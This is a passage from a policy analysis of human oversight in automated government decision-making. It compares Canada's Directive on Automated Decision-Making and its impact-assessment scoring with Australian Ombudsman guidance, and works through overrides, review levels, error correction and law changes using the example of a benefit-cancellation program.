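| Records of human disagreement | No specific duty | Overrides of a decision or assessment |
| Use of those records | No specific duty | Identify problems and take corrective action |
| Training | Adequate training for employees | Training for each employee who develops, uses or manages the system, or makes decisions relating to it |
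| Human role | "Human intervention" when appropriate | "Human involvement" when appropriate |

Under the draft, a department would have to learn from overrides, client complaints and unexpected impacts. Suppose officers override forty cancellations in a year and write "in hospital" beside fifteen. The department could have the program check for a hospital stay before making a recommendation, and could look into whether the program is missing people with other good excuses. Without a record of the reasons, officers would fix individual cases but the program would keep making the same recommendation.

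The draft sensibly covers assessments as well as decisions, because many systems subject to the Directive only score or sort cases for an officer. But an override is easiest to record when there is a definite result to reject. If a program summarizes a file and the officer ignores a misleading sentence in the summary, a department could reasonably say that the officer has not overridden anything under the draft's wording, and there would be no record of the disagreement.

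The last row of the table shows a small change in the opposite direction. An officer who intervenes changes what would otherwise happen, while an officer can be involved just by taking part.

The draft, which was open for consultation until 8 January 2025, is not a safe guide to the exact duty now in force, because the final text follows it only in part. In its October 2025 guidance, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat refers to senior officials approving assessments and to a second clause on reporting, both of which first appeared in the draft. But the same guidance cites the duty to consult lawyers as subsection 6.3.12, which was 6.3.10 in the draft, so the Secretariat must have rearranged or added clauses in the part on overrides. The amendments strengthened monitoring, but the numbering alone does not show whether the final text kept the draft's wording of the duty to record overrides.

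Under the same guidance, departments preparing an Algorithmic Impact Assessment should gather information about the record of the system's recommendations or decisions and any accompanying log or explanation. The guidance also lists audit trails among the measures that reduce risk. Both can be used to study overrides if the trail includes what the officer did next.

### Powers that officials do not use

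Even when an agency provides everything legally and technically needed for an override, its staff may almost never use it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how European Union institutions handle personal data, collected examples in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The example closest to the benefit case is from Poland, where public employment offices used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort jobseekers into three categories based on data such as age, education and work history. The category determined how much help a person received.

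Client advisers in those offices had the authority to override the category, but they had heavy workloads, too little training, and no clear guidelines on when or how to use that authority. The way the system presented its results also made it hard to judge whether they suited the client. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. Although the advisers formally supervised the algorithm, the EDPS concluded that they could not meaningfully intervene.

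The Polish managers are the most troubling part of the case, because instructions to software designers would not have affected what they did. If a national office expects an explanation for every departure from the algorithm, a local manager can avoid trouble by allowing none. Advisers also lacked time. Even a prominent override button is useless to an adviser with people waiting if finding a reason to press it takes twenty minutes.

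More information does not always help either. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for fictional patients, some with recommendations from a machine learning system. When the recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately. A short, tidy reason, such as telling a welfare officer "no form received, three reminders sent", can persuade people instead of helping them check. It would be better to show the officer gaps in the system's information, for instance that nobody has confirmed the claimant's address for two years.

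Some people may also not want to correct the system. In a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, also reported by the EDPS, 1,400 professionals took part in experiments on hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests before fairness. Hiring and lending differ greatly from decisions about statutory benefits, and public officials have legal duties that bank staff do not. Still, officials may well side with the computer if their agency measures them by the number of files they close.

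These findings are a good reason not to treat an override power as sufficient, but a weaker reason to go without one, because an agency can check whether its staff use the power and change the conditions if they don't. The obvious first step is to record overrides. If Polish offices had reported theirs and someone had compared the reports, an office with none would have stood out.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, offers practical steps for this. It suggests recording and analysing every override and reporting to management how often overrides occur. Several items closely match the Polish problems. An operator's task description should state that overriding is allowed, each shift should have a maximum workload, and the override command should be easy to reach. Staff should also be able to halt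 the whole system when they suspect a wider fault, without fear of reprisal.

An override rate is hard to interpret by itself. Suppose the welfare program recommends 10,000 cancellations in a year and officers reject 20. The program may be nearly always right, or officers may be accepting its recommendations too readily. To find out, the agency could ask experienced colleagues to decide 500 of the accepted cases again without seeing the computer's recommendation. If the colleagues would have continued the payment in 25 of the 500, or 5 per cent, then officers probably accepted about 500 cancellations in the year that a careful person would have rejected, compared with the 20 they did reject.

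Even this figure needs careful interpretation, because two conscientious officials can use the same discretion differently, and a disagreement between them does not prove that either was wrong. The EDPS lists several methods that would help: agencies can document how often operators agree with one another, test how staff decide without the system, and plant false results to see whether anyone notices. The Canadian draft puts complaints and overrides in the same clause, and comparing the two is a simpler way to spot a possible problem. A program that attracts hundreds of complaints and no overrides deserves a closer look.

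A very high override rate is also a warning sign in a system meant to apply a fixed rule. The EDPS argues that a system needing frequent intervention to avoid harm is defectively designed and should not be in use, and for these systems that is right. Where the statute gives officials discretion, frequent overrides may just mean that they are using it, and an agency that tries to reduce the number could lead them to stop.

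Requiring reasons only for overrides can have the same effect. If an officer has to write a paragraph to continue a payment but can cancel it with one keystroke, a busy officer has a reason to cancel. The Australian guides avoid this, at least in principle, by asking officials to record their reasons whichever way they decide. But writing reasons in every case takes time, which was one of the things the Polish advisers lacked.

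## How human review varies with the impact of the decision

An agency that makes thousands of decisions a day cannot have an experienced official study each one. Canada therefore rates every automated system that the Directive covers and requires a human decision only where the rating is high. The rating comes from a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), so a difference of a few points can determine whether an official looks at a person's case. Under the Australian guidance, agencies should also take more care when more is at stake, but they have to work out for themselves what that means.

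### How the AIA produces an impact level

As the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat described it in May 2026, the AIA has 65 questions about risk. Riskier answers earn more points, and the total is the raw impact score, which can go up to 169. The points come from six areas:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Examples of what the questions cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automating, groups served, need for new legal authority |
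| System | 9 | 17 | What it can do, who built it, who is accountable for it |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether it can explain its output, whether it goes on learning |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | The kind of decision |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Effects on rights, health and economic interests, how long they last, whether they are reversible |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Use of personal information, security classification, accuracy |

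The tool then turns the score into a percentage. Up to 25 per cent is Level I, 26 to 50 is Level II, 51 to 75 is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

Only the decision and impact areas mainly measure what happens to the people affected, although the name "impact level" suggests that the whole score does. Together they are worth 60 points, or 36 per cent of the total. The data area alone is worth slightly more than the impact area. A system that scored the maximum in both the decision and impact areas and nothing elsewhere would be at Level II, where the Directive does not require a human decision. A real system with effects that severe would almost certainly use personal information and so score points elsewhere, but it would need about 26 more points to reach Level III.

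This weighting makes some sense, because a system that runs on messy or sensitive data can go wrong in more ways. But it does not quite match the 2023 Directive, where the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat describes the levels by the effects of the decision. In its November 2024 draft, the Government of Canada proposed adding the context, the technology and the data to these descriptions, which would bring them closer to what the questionnaire measures.

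The questionnaire has also grown since autumn 2024, when it had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). It now has 41 mitigation questions. The Government of Canada says that the June 2025 update added more detailed questions about systems, algorithms and impacts. Level II ratings from 2024 and 2026 are therefore based on different versions of the questionnaire.

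### A worked score

Suppose the program that cancels benefits after 14 days has a raw score of 90. That is 53 per cent of 169, so the program is at Level III and an official must make the final decision. The department then answers 41 mitigation questions, worth up to 77 points, on what it is doing about the risks. If it earns at least 80 per cent of those points, which means 62 or more, its raw score falls by 15 per cent.

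If the department has exactly 62 mitigation points, the tool deducts 15 per cent of the raw score of 90, or 13.5 points. That leaves 76.5, or 45 per cent, and the program drops to Level II. The Directive then allows the program to cancel payments without an official looking at them, including that of the woman in hospital. With 61 mitigation points, there would be no deduction, and an official would have to decide her case.

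A department can earn those points without doing anything for her. Of the mitigation questions, 37 are about data quality, privacy and procedural fairness, and a department earns points on them for measures such as an audit trail, reasons produced by the system and a privacy assessment. These questions are worth 67 points, enough to pass the threshold even if the department scores nothing on the four questions about consultation. An audit trail might help her show afterwards what went wrong, but it is a poor substitute for the official who could have telephoned the hospital.

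The deduction is also all or nothing. A department needs at least 62 mitigation points to get it, and scoring 77 does not increase it. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that prioritises active claims list a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The system therefore got no deduction, and its current score stayed at 30, which put it at Level I.

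The phrase "15% is deducted" most naturally means 15 per cent of the raw score, the reading used above. It could also mean 15 percentage points, which would take the benefit program from 53 per cent to 38. Both readings put that program at Level II, but they can put higher-scoring systems at different levels. A system with 105 points, for example, has a raw score of 62 per cent. On the first reading it falls to 53 and stays at Level III, while on the second it falls to 47, which is Level II, and no longer needs a human decision. The deduction moves systems from Level III to Level II if their raw scores are 51 to 59 per cent on the first reading, or 51 to 65 per cent on the second.

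According to the same page, implementing the safeguards that the Directive prescribes "does not alter the impact level". This appears to contradict the deduction, but the two are consistent if the statement refers to measures a department takes after it has its rating. A department cannot reclassify a Level III system as Level II just by training its staff and arranging a peer review. It has to complete a new AIA first.

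The Secretariat asks every department to complete the AIA at the beginning of the design phase and again just before the system goes into use, and the department publishes the second as final. The benefit program might have 50 mitigation points at the design stage, when nobody has built the audit trail or finished the privacy assessment, and 62 by launch. The department would then have planned for an official to decide every cancellation and found, a few weeks before launch, that the Directive no longer required this.

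The Secretariat's advice that a department should choose the lowest-scoring option when it does not know the answer to a question is harder to defend. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it is unsure about, but for the risk questions it makes a system look safer when the department knows less about it. If the team behind the benefit program does not know how some of its data were collected, and a full answer would have added six points, the raw score is 84 instead of 90. That is just under 50 per cent, so the program is at Level II before any deduction. The second AIA should correct this if the team has found out the answer by then.

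### What each level requires

The level determines several safeguards, and four of them bear on whether a competent person examines the system or its decisions. The 2023 text sets them as follows:

| Safeguard | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | System may decide without direct human involvement | Same as Level I | Specific points for human intervention, and a human makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
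| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Training | None | Documentation on the system | Documentation and completed courses | Documentation, recurring courses and a check that staff completed them |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

When the benefit program drops from Level III to Level II, it no longer needs training courses, an official to make the final decision, or approval from the deputy head (the senior public servant who runs the department). It still needs one peer reviewer.

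The safeguards increase at different levels. Peer review starts at Level II, while the rule on human decisions changes only at Level III. The human's role stays the same at Level IV, even though decisions at that level often have irreversible effects. The department instead adds more checking of the system beforehand, by a second expert and by ministers.

No impact level prohibits a system outright. Under the 2023 text, a department could in principle use even a very intrusive system if the Treasury Board approved it, though other laws might prohibit it. During the fourth review, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat consulted on a list of unacceptable uses, which it proposed to put in a different directive. Examples included predicting whether someone will commit an offence from AI profiling alone, and inferring emotions to make a decision without human oversight.

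Training was the safeguard that departed most from the idea of a minimum at every level. A Level I system required none, although staff would still have to explain its results to people who telephoned. The 2024 draft proposed training at every level, matched to each employee's role, with technical and recurring training at Levels III and IV. An older version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's AIA page wrongly listed employee training among the requirements that do not vary by level, although it did vary under the 2023 table. The May 2026 version no longer includes training in that list.

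### Peer review as a check on the score

Peer review is the main point at which someone outside the department's staff examines the impact level. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* tells reviewers to start by comparing the AIA answers with the available evidence and confirming the level. If they find discrepancies that require an updated AIA, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with them. Their final report must include a statement validating the level.

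This could change the benefit program's impact level. The program has only the minimum 62 mitigation points, so if a reviewer found that the department had claimed one point for an audit trail it did not have, the program would return to Level III. Reviewers should also receive a description of the points where a human can intervene, the training materials, and evidence of testing. They do not have to reproduce the system's outputs.

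The guide keeps the minimums in the 2023 table, which are one expert at Levels II and III and two at Level IV. It also requires two independent reports at Level IV. It strongly recommends several experts at every level, because few people know both the technology and the ethical questions well. Reviewers normally need at least five years' relevant work experience. The guide suggests allowing one to three months for the review.

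The 2023 text gave departments the alternative of publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. This is a poor check on the impact level, because a journal's referees judge whether an article is sound and interesting and have no particular reason to verify how many points the department claimed for consultation. The 2024 draft left the option out, and the guide does not mention it.

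The reviewer's independence has limits. The department chooses the reviewer, writes the statement of work and may pay for the review. The guide lists payment as a possible conflict of interest that the reviewer should disclose. It recommends choosing experts from outside the department and advises against having two departments review each other's systems. The reviewer can call a problem major, but the report then goes to the assistant deputy minister in charge of the program "for consideration". The department has to publish the review or a plain summary before launch, but the Secretariat only encourages it to publish its response to the review.

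The larger gap is at Level I, where there is no reviewer. A department that wrongly places its system at Level I by underestimating its impact also avoids the review that might have exposed the mistake. Secretariat staff oversee compliance and can help a department answer the questions, and outsiders can see what the department claimed in the published AIA. Neither involves an expert with access to the system checking each answer before launch.

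### The rule on human decisions since 2019

The rule that a human must make the final decision in high-impact cases is older than the 2023 table. For high-risk systems, the clause on ensuring human intervention in the Government of Canada's 2021 edition already required humans to intervene during the process and make the final decision. The rule probably goes back to the launch in 2019, because the Secretariat's summary of the first review, which led to the 2021 edition, lists better transparency and quality assurance, updated references and clearer requirements, but no new rule about who decides.

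The 2023 text does not say what the human should do at the "specific human intervention points" it requires at Levels III and IV. An officer who handles 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and could comply with the rule as written by clicking "accept" every time.

The November 2024 draft proposed giving people more to do at Levels III and IV. They would review the system's decisions or recommendations "for accuracy and appropriateness", and could override both decisions and assessments. Reviewing for accuracy means checking whether the record is right, for example whether the review form really is missing. Reviewing for appropriateness is closer to discretion, because the official can consider whether cancelling is the right response for someone in hospital.

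The draft would also have changed the lower levels. The system could still decide without direct human involvement, but people would take part in quality assurance and be able to override its decisions. A Level II benefit program could therefore keep cancelling payments by itself while officials examined a sample of cases. If they examined 500 of 10,000 cancellations, the woman in hospital would have a one in twenty chance of having her case included. If it wasn't, she would benefit only if the officials noticed a pattern in the cases they did examine and the department went back to correct earlier ones.

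The draft proposed that the assistant deputy minister responsible for the program approve the operation of Level I and II systems, which required no approval under the 2023 text. The deputy head would still approve Level III systems, and the Treasury Board would still approve Level IV systems.

The Directive text in force since June 2025 keeps the link between impact and human involvement. In May 2026 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat still listed the "extent of human involvement" among the requirements that increase at higher impact levels. The official summary of the 2025 amendments does not mention any change to the boundary between Levels II and III. These sources do not show that the draft's sentences on quality assurance or appropriateness became part of the Directive, and the final text differs from the draft in other places.

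### Risk in the Australian guidance

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2025 guide has no comparable table. It advises giving harmful decisions more scrutiny, but it sets no levels and doesn't specify when the harm is serious enough to need a human decision. Two agencies with the same system could both say they had applied more scrutiny, even if one paid for outside testing and had officials check every refusal while the other had a manager reread the business rules.

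The lack of impact levels matters less in Australia than it would in Canada, because the Australian guide has a separate test for discretion that applies however small the harm. It matters most for decisions that involve no discretion but have severe effects, such as ending a pension under a fixed rule. For these decisions, the guide offers little beyond its advice on scrutiny.

Australia's federal government also has a policy on the responsible use of AI, which includes an impact assessment that rates the risk of a proposed use. This is closer to the Canadian method, but it covers only AI. Under the OECD definition, an AI system must infer how to produce its output. The benefit program does not meet that definition because it only counts to 14, checks for a form and cancels the benefit. Most of the systems that worried the Administrative Review Council in 2004 were of this kind, and an assessment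 confined to AI would miss them even if they stopped thousands of payments by mistake.

Canada's Directive instead covers automated systems used in administrative decisions, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat stresses that it is not limited to AI. It excludes AI that has no part in those decisions, such as a system supporting policy work, though an AI policy would cover it. The Canadian boundary is more useful to someone who has lost a benefit, because the loss affects her in the same way whether the program learned its rule from data or a public servant wrote it.

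### Arguments for and against levels

One reason to set different levels of human review is that staff time is limited. If a parks agency receives 100,000 requests for camping refunds and an official spends ten minutes on each, the work takes nearly 17,000 hours, or about ten people for a year. The same ten people could spend an hour and forty minutes on each of 10,000 disability claims. If an agency requires a human to review everything, the reviews will probably be rushed, and the people with the most at stake will get no more attention than people requesting camping refunds.

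Administrative law already works partly in this way. The 2023 Directive defines procedural fairness as a duty that increases with the significance of the decision. A person facing deportation is entitled to a fuller hearing than someone asking for $60 back. The EDPS (2026) takes a similar view of human oversight in its checklist for EU institutions. High-risk processing needs formal and robust arrangements, while lower-risk processing may justify lighter ones. But all oversight should at least be clearly defined, documented and supported by suitable training. The 2023 Directive set no such minimum for training at Level I.

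Levels are also predictable. A project team can fill in the AIA at the start of design and learn whether it must budget for officials to make final decisions, which is much cheaper than finding out after building the interface. Everyone answers the same questions, and the answers are public. An outsider who sees a Level III rating knows that a human is supposed to make each decision and can ask whether one does. The Ombudsman's advice on scrutiny contains no equally definite commitment that an outsider could check.

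The Law Commission of Ontario (2025), a provincial law reform body, accepts the risk-based approach but recommends backing it with legislation that would require impact assessments, set explicit criteria for high-risk and prohibited systems, and provide independent oversight of individual systems. Independent oversight would address the weakest part of the Canadian arrangement, which is that departments score their own systems.

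The people who fill in the form have a reason to avoid a high score. It can mean extra reviews, a deputy head's approval and a permanent staff of decision-makers, whose cost the project may have been meant to remove. This can affect the result even if nobody lies, because whether an effect on someone's income is moderate or high is a matter of judgement, and a team that believes in its project will tend to choose the lower rating. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, warns that ratings from tools like the AIA can create risks when people make errors or misread them, especially where guidance and documentation are poor.

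The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat received 20 submissions in the first round of consultation on the third review. Most supported its proposals, but for later reviews stakeholders asked for stronger oversight, better AIAs and a study of whether the existing requirements worked. In response, the Secretariat later proposed that the responsible assistant deputy minister approve the AIA and sign a report confirming compliance. That official is senior, but also runs the program and would have to find any extra staff the score required.

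In any system of levels, a small difference in score can also change the requirements. On the 2026 scale, 85 points is 50.3 per cent and 86 points is 50.9. The bands are in whole percentages, so if the tool rounds to the nearest one, the first system would be at Level II and the second at Level III. A single point out of 169 would then determine whether a human must be involved in every case. Departments need thresholds to know which requirements apply, but any AIA with a score near 50 per cent deserves close scrutiny.

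Even if every department scores itself honestly, Level I and II systems can make so many decisions that a small proportion of bad ones affects many people. If a program refuses 200,000 small claims a year and a careful official would have allowed one in a hundred of them, 2,000 people lose money that the official would have paid them. Each can challenge the refusal but has to find the time to do it, and the cases may look unrelated to whoever receives them. The Secretariat takes volume into account by suggesting more frequent reviews of the AIA when a system handles many cases or clients. These reviews may reveal the problem sooner, but they do not require an official to look at any of the 2,000 claims.

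At the upper levels, human reviewers may add too little. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, notes that a human in the loop sometimes acts as a rubber stamp. The Polish advisers, for example, almost never overrode their algorithm. If Level III officials behave the same way, Levels II and III differ less than the table suggests, and the department has paid for staff without getting much judgement from them. The remedy is to check what those officials do, because removing them would not supply the missing judgement.

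The most important objection for discretion is that the levels measure a decision's impact, and the rule against fettering doesn't depend on impact. The camping refund showed that the rule applies in full even when little is at stake, so a low rating does not relax it. Procedural fairness does come in degrees, so it makes sense to give a fuller explanation or a more thorough review when more is at stake.

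The two ideas can be combined. Peer review, training and senior approval cost money and protect against mistakes in the system as a whole, so they can reasonably increase with the impact level. Whether an official must make the decision depends first on the statute, and the impact level should only be used to require a human decision-maker where the statute does not already do so.

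## How the instruments treat unusual cases, errors and changes in the law

An official can only correct a result that somebody notices is wrong. The program that cancels benefits after 14 days can go wrong without anything on the screen looking odd, because the file still shows that no form arrived by the deadline and the payment was cancelled. The facts of a case may not fit any of the program's fields, as when the recipient is in hospital. The data or the code may be wrong, for instance if the program counts from the day the agency printed the reminder instead of the day it posted it. Or the legislature may extend the deadline to 28 days while the code still counts to 14.

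### A form with no place for the reason

Exception handling covers how a system detects a case its rules do not fit and what then happens to that case. Detection is hard in the hospital example because the program records only that no form has arrived, which is the same whether a recipient threw the letters away or is in hospital. When the woman gets home on day 40, the online form has fields for her income, her address and who lives with her, but none for explaining why she is late.

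The Commonwealth Ombudsman warns about forms like this in the 2025 guide. Narrow questions, fields and labels can favour one type of answer, so that an agency decides without enough information and doesn't realise it needs more. The Ombudsman recommends deriving each field from the system's business rules (the written statements of what the program should do), and deriving those rules from the legislation. This works for facts that the statute lists, such as age or income, but less well for the word "may", because the statute doesn't list the reasons for leaving a benefit unchanged. A designer who followed the advice literally would include a field for the date of receipt but none for hospital stays.

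The woman needs an open question, such as "Is there anything else we should know?" Other parts of the guide support adding one. Business rules should not narrow the meaning of the legislation, and the checklist asks whether reviewers have looked for discretion that is "narrowly modelled or fettered". Agencies should also invite outsiders to supply scenarios that test the system's limits. A hospital social worker, for example, would probably think of this one readily. The checklist also recommends "known outcome" tests, in which the staff responsible for the policy decide the right answer beforehand and compare it with the program's. For the hospital scenario, the right answer is "send to an official" rather than "cancel" or "continue".

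An open question does not help her while she is still in the ward. When ignoring a system can lead to an adverse decision, the Ombudsman tells agencies to explain clearly how to respond, what will happen if people don't, and where to get help. Support must include channels such as the telephone, and the checklist asks whether people receive notice before a decision. A phone call might reach her in the ward, where she is unlikely to see a fourth letter sent to her empty house.

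The guide gives much less detail on what happens next. It does not tell agencies to make the program stop and pass a case to an official when the case doesn't fit. The requirement that a trained officer be able to decide by hand concerns system failures. Staff who cannot explain a decision must know where to refer the customer, but that referral comes after the decision. The governance chapter keeps the 2019 edition's on-screen notice and its warning about constraining the official, but both are for cases that have already reached an official.

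### What each text would do for her

The texts lead to quite different designs:

| Text | Likely design | Where the text is silent |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 principles on discretion | The program lists people with no form on file, and an official decides every case | How the official would find out about the hospital |
| Ombudsman's 2025 guide | Warning before cancellation, telephone support, an open question on the form, and legal advice before automating the choice | When the program must stop and pass a case on |
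| Directive (2023 text), Levels I and II | The program may cancel, and she then learns how to challenge the decision | How to detect an unusual case beforehand |
| Directive (2023 text), Levels III and IV | An official makes the final decision | What the official should look for beyond the program's data |

The Administrative Review Council's principles on discretion do not depend on a way of detecting unusual cases, but an official who has only the program's list has no more information than the program.

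In Canada, most of what the Directive provides for a person with an unusual case applies after the decision has been made. The required notice tells clients that a computer will be involved in the decision, but it doesn't warn them that a payment is about to stop. Under the 2023 text from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, a department running a Level I system only had to publish an explanation of "common decision results", so it did not have to explain an unusual one. At higher levels, a person who lost a benefit was to receive an individual explanation.

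The Directive does not cover mandatory-field checks, which leaves another gap. If the online form cannot be submitted until the woman picks one of four reasons for lateness, and being in hospital is not among them, the check keeps her explanation out of the file. The department could reply that the form only checks for blanks. But if its staff used their own judgement to choose the four reasons, the better view is that the list is part of an automated system that the Directive covers, because it limits what an official can learn about her.

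A workable way to reach an official would not take much staff time. If 10,000 people miss the deadline in a year and 400 of them answer the open question, officials who spend 20 minutes on each answer need about 133 hours. Reading all 10,000 files at that rate would take more than 3,300 hours. The agency could keep paying the 400 until someone has looked at their cases. It could also telephone people who unexpectedly say nothing, such as a recipient who has returned every form on time for six years. The agency would still miss some cases, and a few people would use the open question just to delay a cancellation they deserved.

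### Finding and correcting errors

Errors in data often start when one system takes data from another. Two agencies may both have a field called "spouse", but if one counts only married couples and the other includes couples who live together, the program will apply the correct rule to incorrect information. The Commonwealth Ombudsman uses "spouse" and "income" as examples of terms that agencies should define together early in a project, and says agencies should consider letting people dispute data that came from a third party. On errors in code, the Ombudsman points out that publishing the business rules does not prove that programmers implemented them correctly. Policy staff therefore have to take part in testing.

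The main tool for finding an error afterwards is the audit trail, a record of how the system got from the facts to the result. The system should generate it automatically, link each decision point to the relevant legislation, policy or procedure, and prevent users from altering it. If the program counted from the printing date, the trail would contain that date, and a reviewer could compare it with the postmark. In the hospital case, the trail would be complete and accurate but would not help, because it records the facts the program used and her illness was not one of them.

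People affected by a decision should get a statement of reasons, which has to be more than a printout of the outcome. It should normally set out the findings of fact, the evidence for them, the legal power used, and the ways to challenge the decision. It should also explain why the decision was better than the alternatives, which is difficult if the agency's program did not compare any. The agency can then have an official consider the case and write the explanation, or acknowledge that nobody considered it. The Ombudsman lets officials edit these statements to make them easier to understand. An official could also add a comparison of alternatives that never took place, which is a good reason to keep the audit trail locked.

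Customers must be able to dispute a decision. If the statute doesn't provide for review, the agency should offer review by a staff member, and customers should be able to complain to the Ombudsman or go to a tribunal or court. But review usually fixes one case at a time. If the counting error cancelled 3,000 people's payments too early and 40 of them succeeded on review, the other 2,960 would still be without their money.

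For this reason the Ombudsman wants a remediation plan in place before the system goes into use. The plan should cover how the agency will find everyone affected and what it can do for them, such as suspending the decisions, remaking them individually or granting large-scale waivers. A waiver quickly helps people whom the agency wrongly told to repay something, but when the agency has wrongly stopped someone's payment, it has to work out what it owes her. The checklist also covers whether the system can change many decisions at once. A system that could cancel thousands of payments overnight but only restore them one by one would not meet this criterion.

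### Errors under the Directive

The Canadian provisions are shorter, and it takes some care to separate what is in force from what the Government of Canada only proposed in its November 2024 draft:

| Subject | 2023 text | November 2024 draft | In force since June 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring outcomes | Scheduled checks for unintentional outcomes and for compliance with legislation | Adds unfair outcomes and human rights | Yes, at every level; the added words are uncertain |
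| Complaints and unexpected impacts | No specific duty to record them | Record them and use them to correct problems | Uncertain |
| Recourse | Give clients the options that apply | Options must also be timely, effective and easy to access | Yes, at every level; the added standard is uncertain |
| Continuity | Recovery and continuity plans at the highest levels, nothing at Level I | Clause removed | Uncertain |

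The "yes" entries are based on October 2025 guidance from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which lists monitoring and recourse among the duties that are the same at every impact level. The Government of Canada's summary of the June 2025 amendments does not make clear whether departments must now record complaints.

Judging by the clause numbers, the continuity clause may well have survived. The 2023 text had three clauses, including the one on continuity, between those on gender-based analysis and legal advice. The draft had only two. The October 2025 guidance numbers the gender-based analysis and legal advice clauses 6.3.8 and 6.3.12, which again leaves room for three, though a different clause could have taken the place of the one on continuity.

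Monitoring outcomes could catch the counting error if someone compares cancellations with posting dates. It could also uncover problems that can't be seen in any single file, such as cancellations doubling in one town after its post office closed. The draft's duty to record unexpected impacts would have covered that increase even if nobody complained. Complaints can add information missing from the data, and one is probably the department's first record of a hospital stay.

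The continuity plans in the 2023 text were for times when the system was unavailable. Everyone notices an outage, but a program with a counting error can keep running without anyone noticing. The Australian guide covers both outages and errors. If an agency cannot fix an error at once, managers can tell officers what is wrong and how to work around it, and a trained officer must be able to make the decision by hand and explain it to the applicant. Deciding by hand gets harder over time, as fewer staff remember how to do it.

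### When the law changes and the code does not

If Parliament extends the deadline from 14 days to 28 on 1 July, a program that lawfully cancelled payments after 14 days in June will do so unlawfully from that date unless someone updates it. Agencies have long known about this problem. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Assistance in Administrative Decision-Making* (2007) already had a chapter on implementation and maintenance.

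In the 2025 edition, the Commonwealth Ombudsman starts with the business rules. Each rule needs authority in legislation, and the part of the agency responsible for the policy should verify it. The rules should follow the structure of the statute, and each should cite the section it comes from. When Parliament amends the section on review forms, for example, staff can search for its number and find every rule that depends on it. They should test the system after each modification, working up from the legislation. The checklist also covers whether the agency has a named owner for maintenance and enough money for it, which a project team can easily forget after launch.

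If the agency cannot change the code by 1 July, it can place an alert in the system as soon as the policy changes and turn off automatic payment cancellations. Officials then decide those cases by hand until the code is updated.

The agency also has to keep the old rule, because an official may need to reconsider in September a cancellation made in early June, when the deadline was still 14 days. The Ombudsman calls for versioning, which means that the system can run the rules as they stood on an earlier date. Which version applies can be a legal question. If the agency sent a reminder on 20 June, the old deadline falls on 4 July and the new one on 18 July. The amending statute should settle which deadline applies, and the program has to follow it.

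This scheme works badly for court rulings and learned models. The guide's maintenance passages mention changes in legislation, policy and procedure, but not court rulings. If a court held that officials must always consider illness before cancelling, the words of the section would stay the same and a search for its number would find nothing new, so someone has to read the judgments. Learned models are a problem because versioning assumes rules that staff can edit. A model trained on cancellations under the 14-day deadline has no line containing the number 14, and on 1 July the agency has no files decided under the new law to retrain it on.

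### Whether the duty to update the AIA catches a new statute

Canadian departments must review and update an AIA on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes. Scheduled review was already being discussed before the 2023 text. The Government of Canada's consultation paper, *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, includes periodic review and contingency planning among its headings on challenges and risks.

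Whether a change in the statute alone triggers an update depends on how it affects the system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat counts a change in the population of clients as a significant modification, so an amendment that extends the benefit to students would probably require a new AIA. Regular maintenance does not count. Replacing 14 with 28 in the code looks like maintenance, though one could argue that it affects who loses a payment and so changes how the system functions. If the department changes nothing, the system's functions and scope stay the same, so on a plain reading the trigger does not apply. This is the most dangerous of the three cases because the program's decisions no longer comply with the law.

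A scheduled review may later catch a mismatch between the code and the statute. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews where a system's environment changes rapidly, but departments choose the interval. Even a prompt update to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) might miss the mismatch, since the AIA scores risks and does not involve comparing the code with the statute line by line.

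The duty to monitor outcomes is a better safeguard here, because departments must use it to verify compliance with the program's legislation. This duty was already in the Government of Canada's 2021 edition. However, this monitoring is also done on a schedule, so a department that checks every January could start cancelling payments unlawfully in July and not find out until the following January.

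An amendment can also change whether the Directive applies. The program needs no AIA while the statute provides that the department "must" cancel after 14 days. If Parliament changes "must" to "may", the same program arguably comes within the Directive. But the department would have no AIA to update and no scheduled review to prompt a reassessment, so it would depend on a lawyer or policy officer remembering that the program exists.

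### Appeals and quick review

People can appeal a wrong decision only if they know that something went wrong. The woman comes home to a letter that accurately explains that the agency cancelled her payment because it did not receive her form within 14 days. Unless the letter also mentions that an official could have let the payment continue, she has little reason to think the decision was a mistake. A person affected by the counting error would have to compare two dates, one of which the agency may never have told her. After the amendment, a person would have to know that Parliament had changed the deadline.

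Others will suspect a mistake but not appeal, because they are ill, have no help with the paperwork, or doubt that the sum is worth the trouble. Appeals therefore give the agency a distorted picture of its errors. If 1,000 people wrongly lose payments and 150 appeal and win, the appeal figures will include only 15 per cent of the errors, and people who spent months in hospital are likely to be under-represented among the 150. A successful appeal can also come too late, for example when it restores payments in March to someone who was evicted in January.

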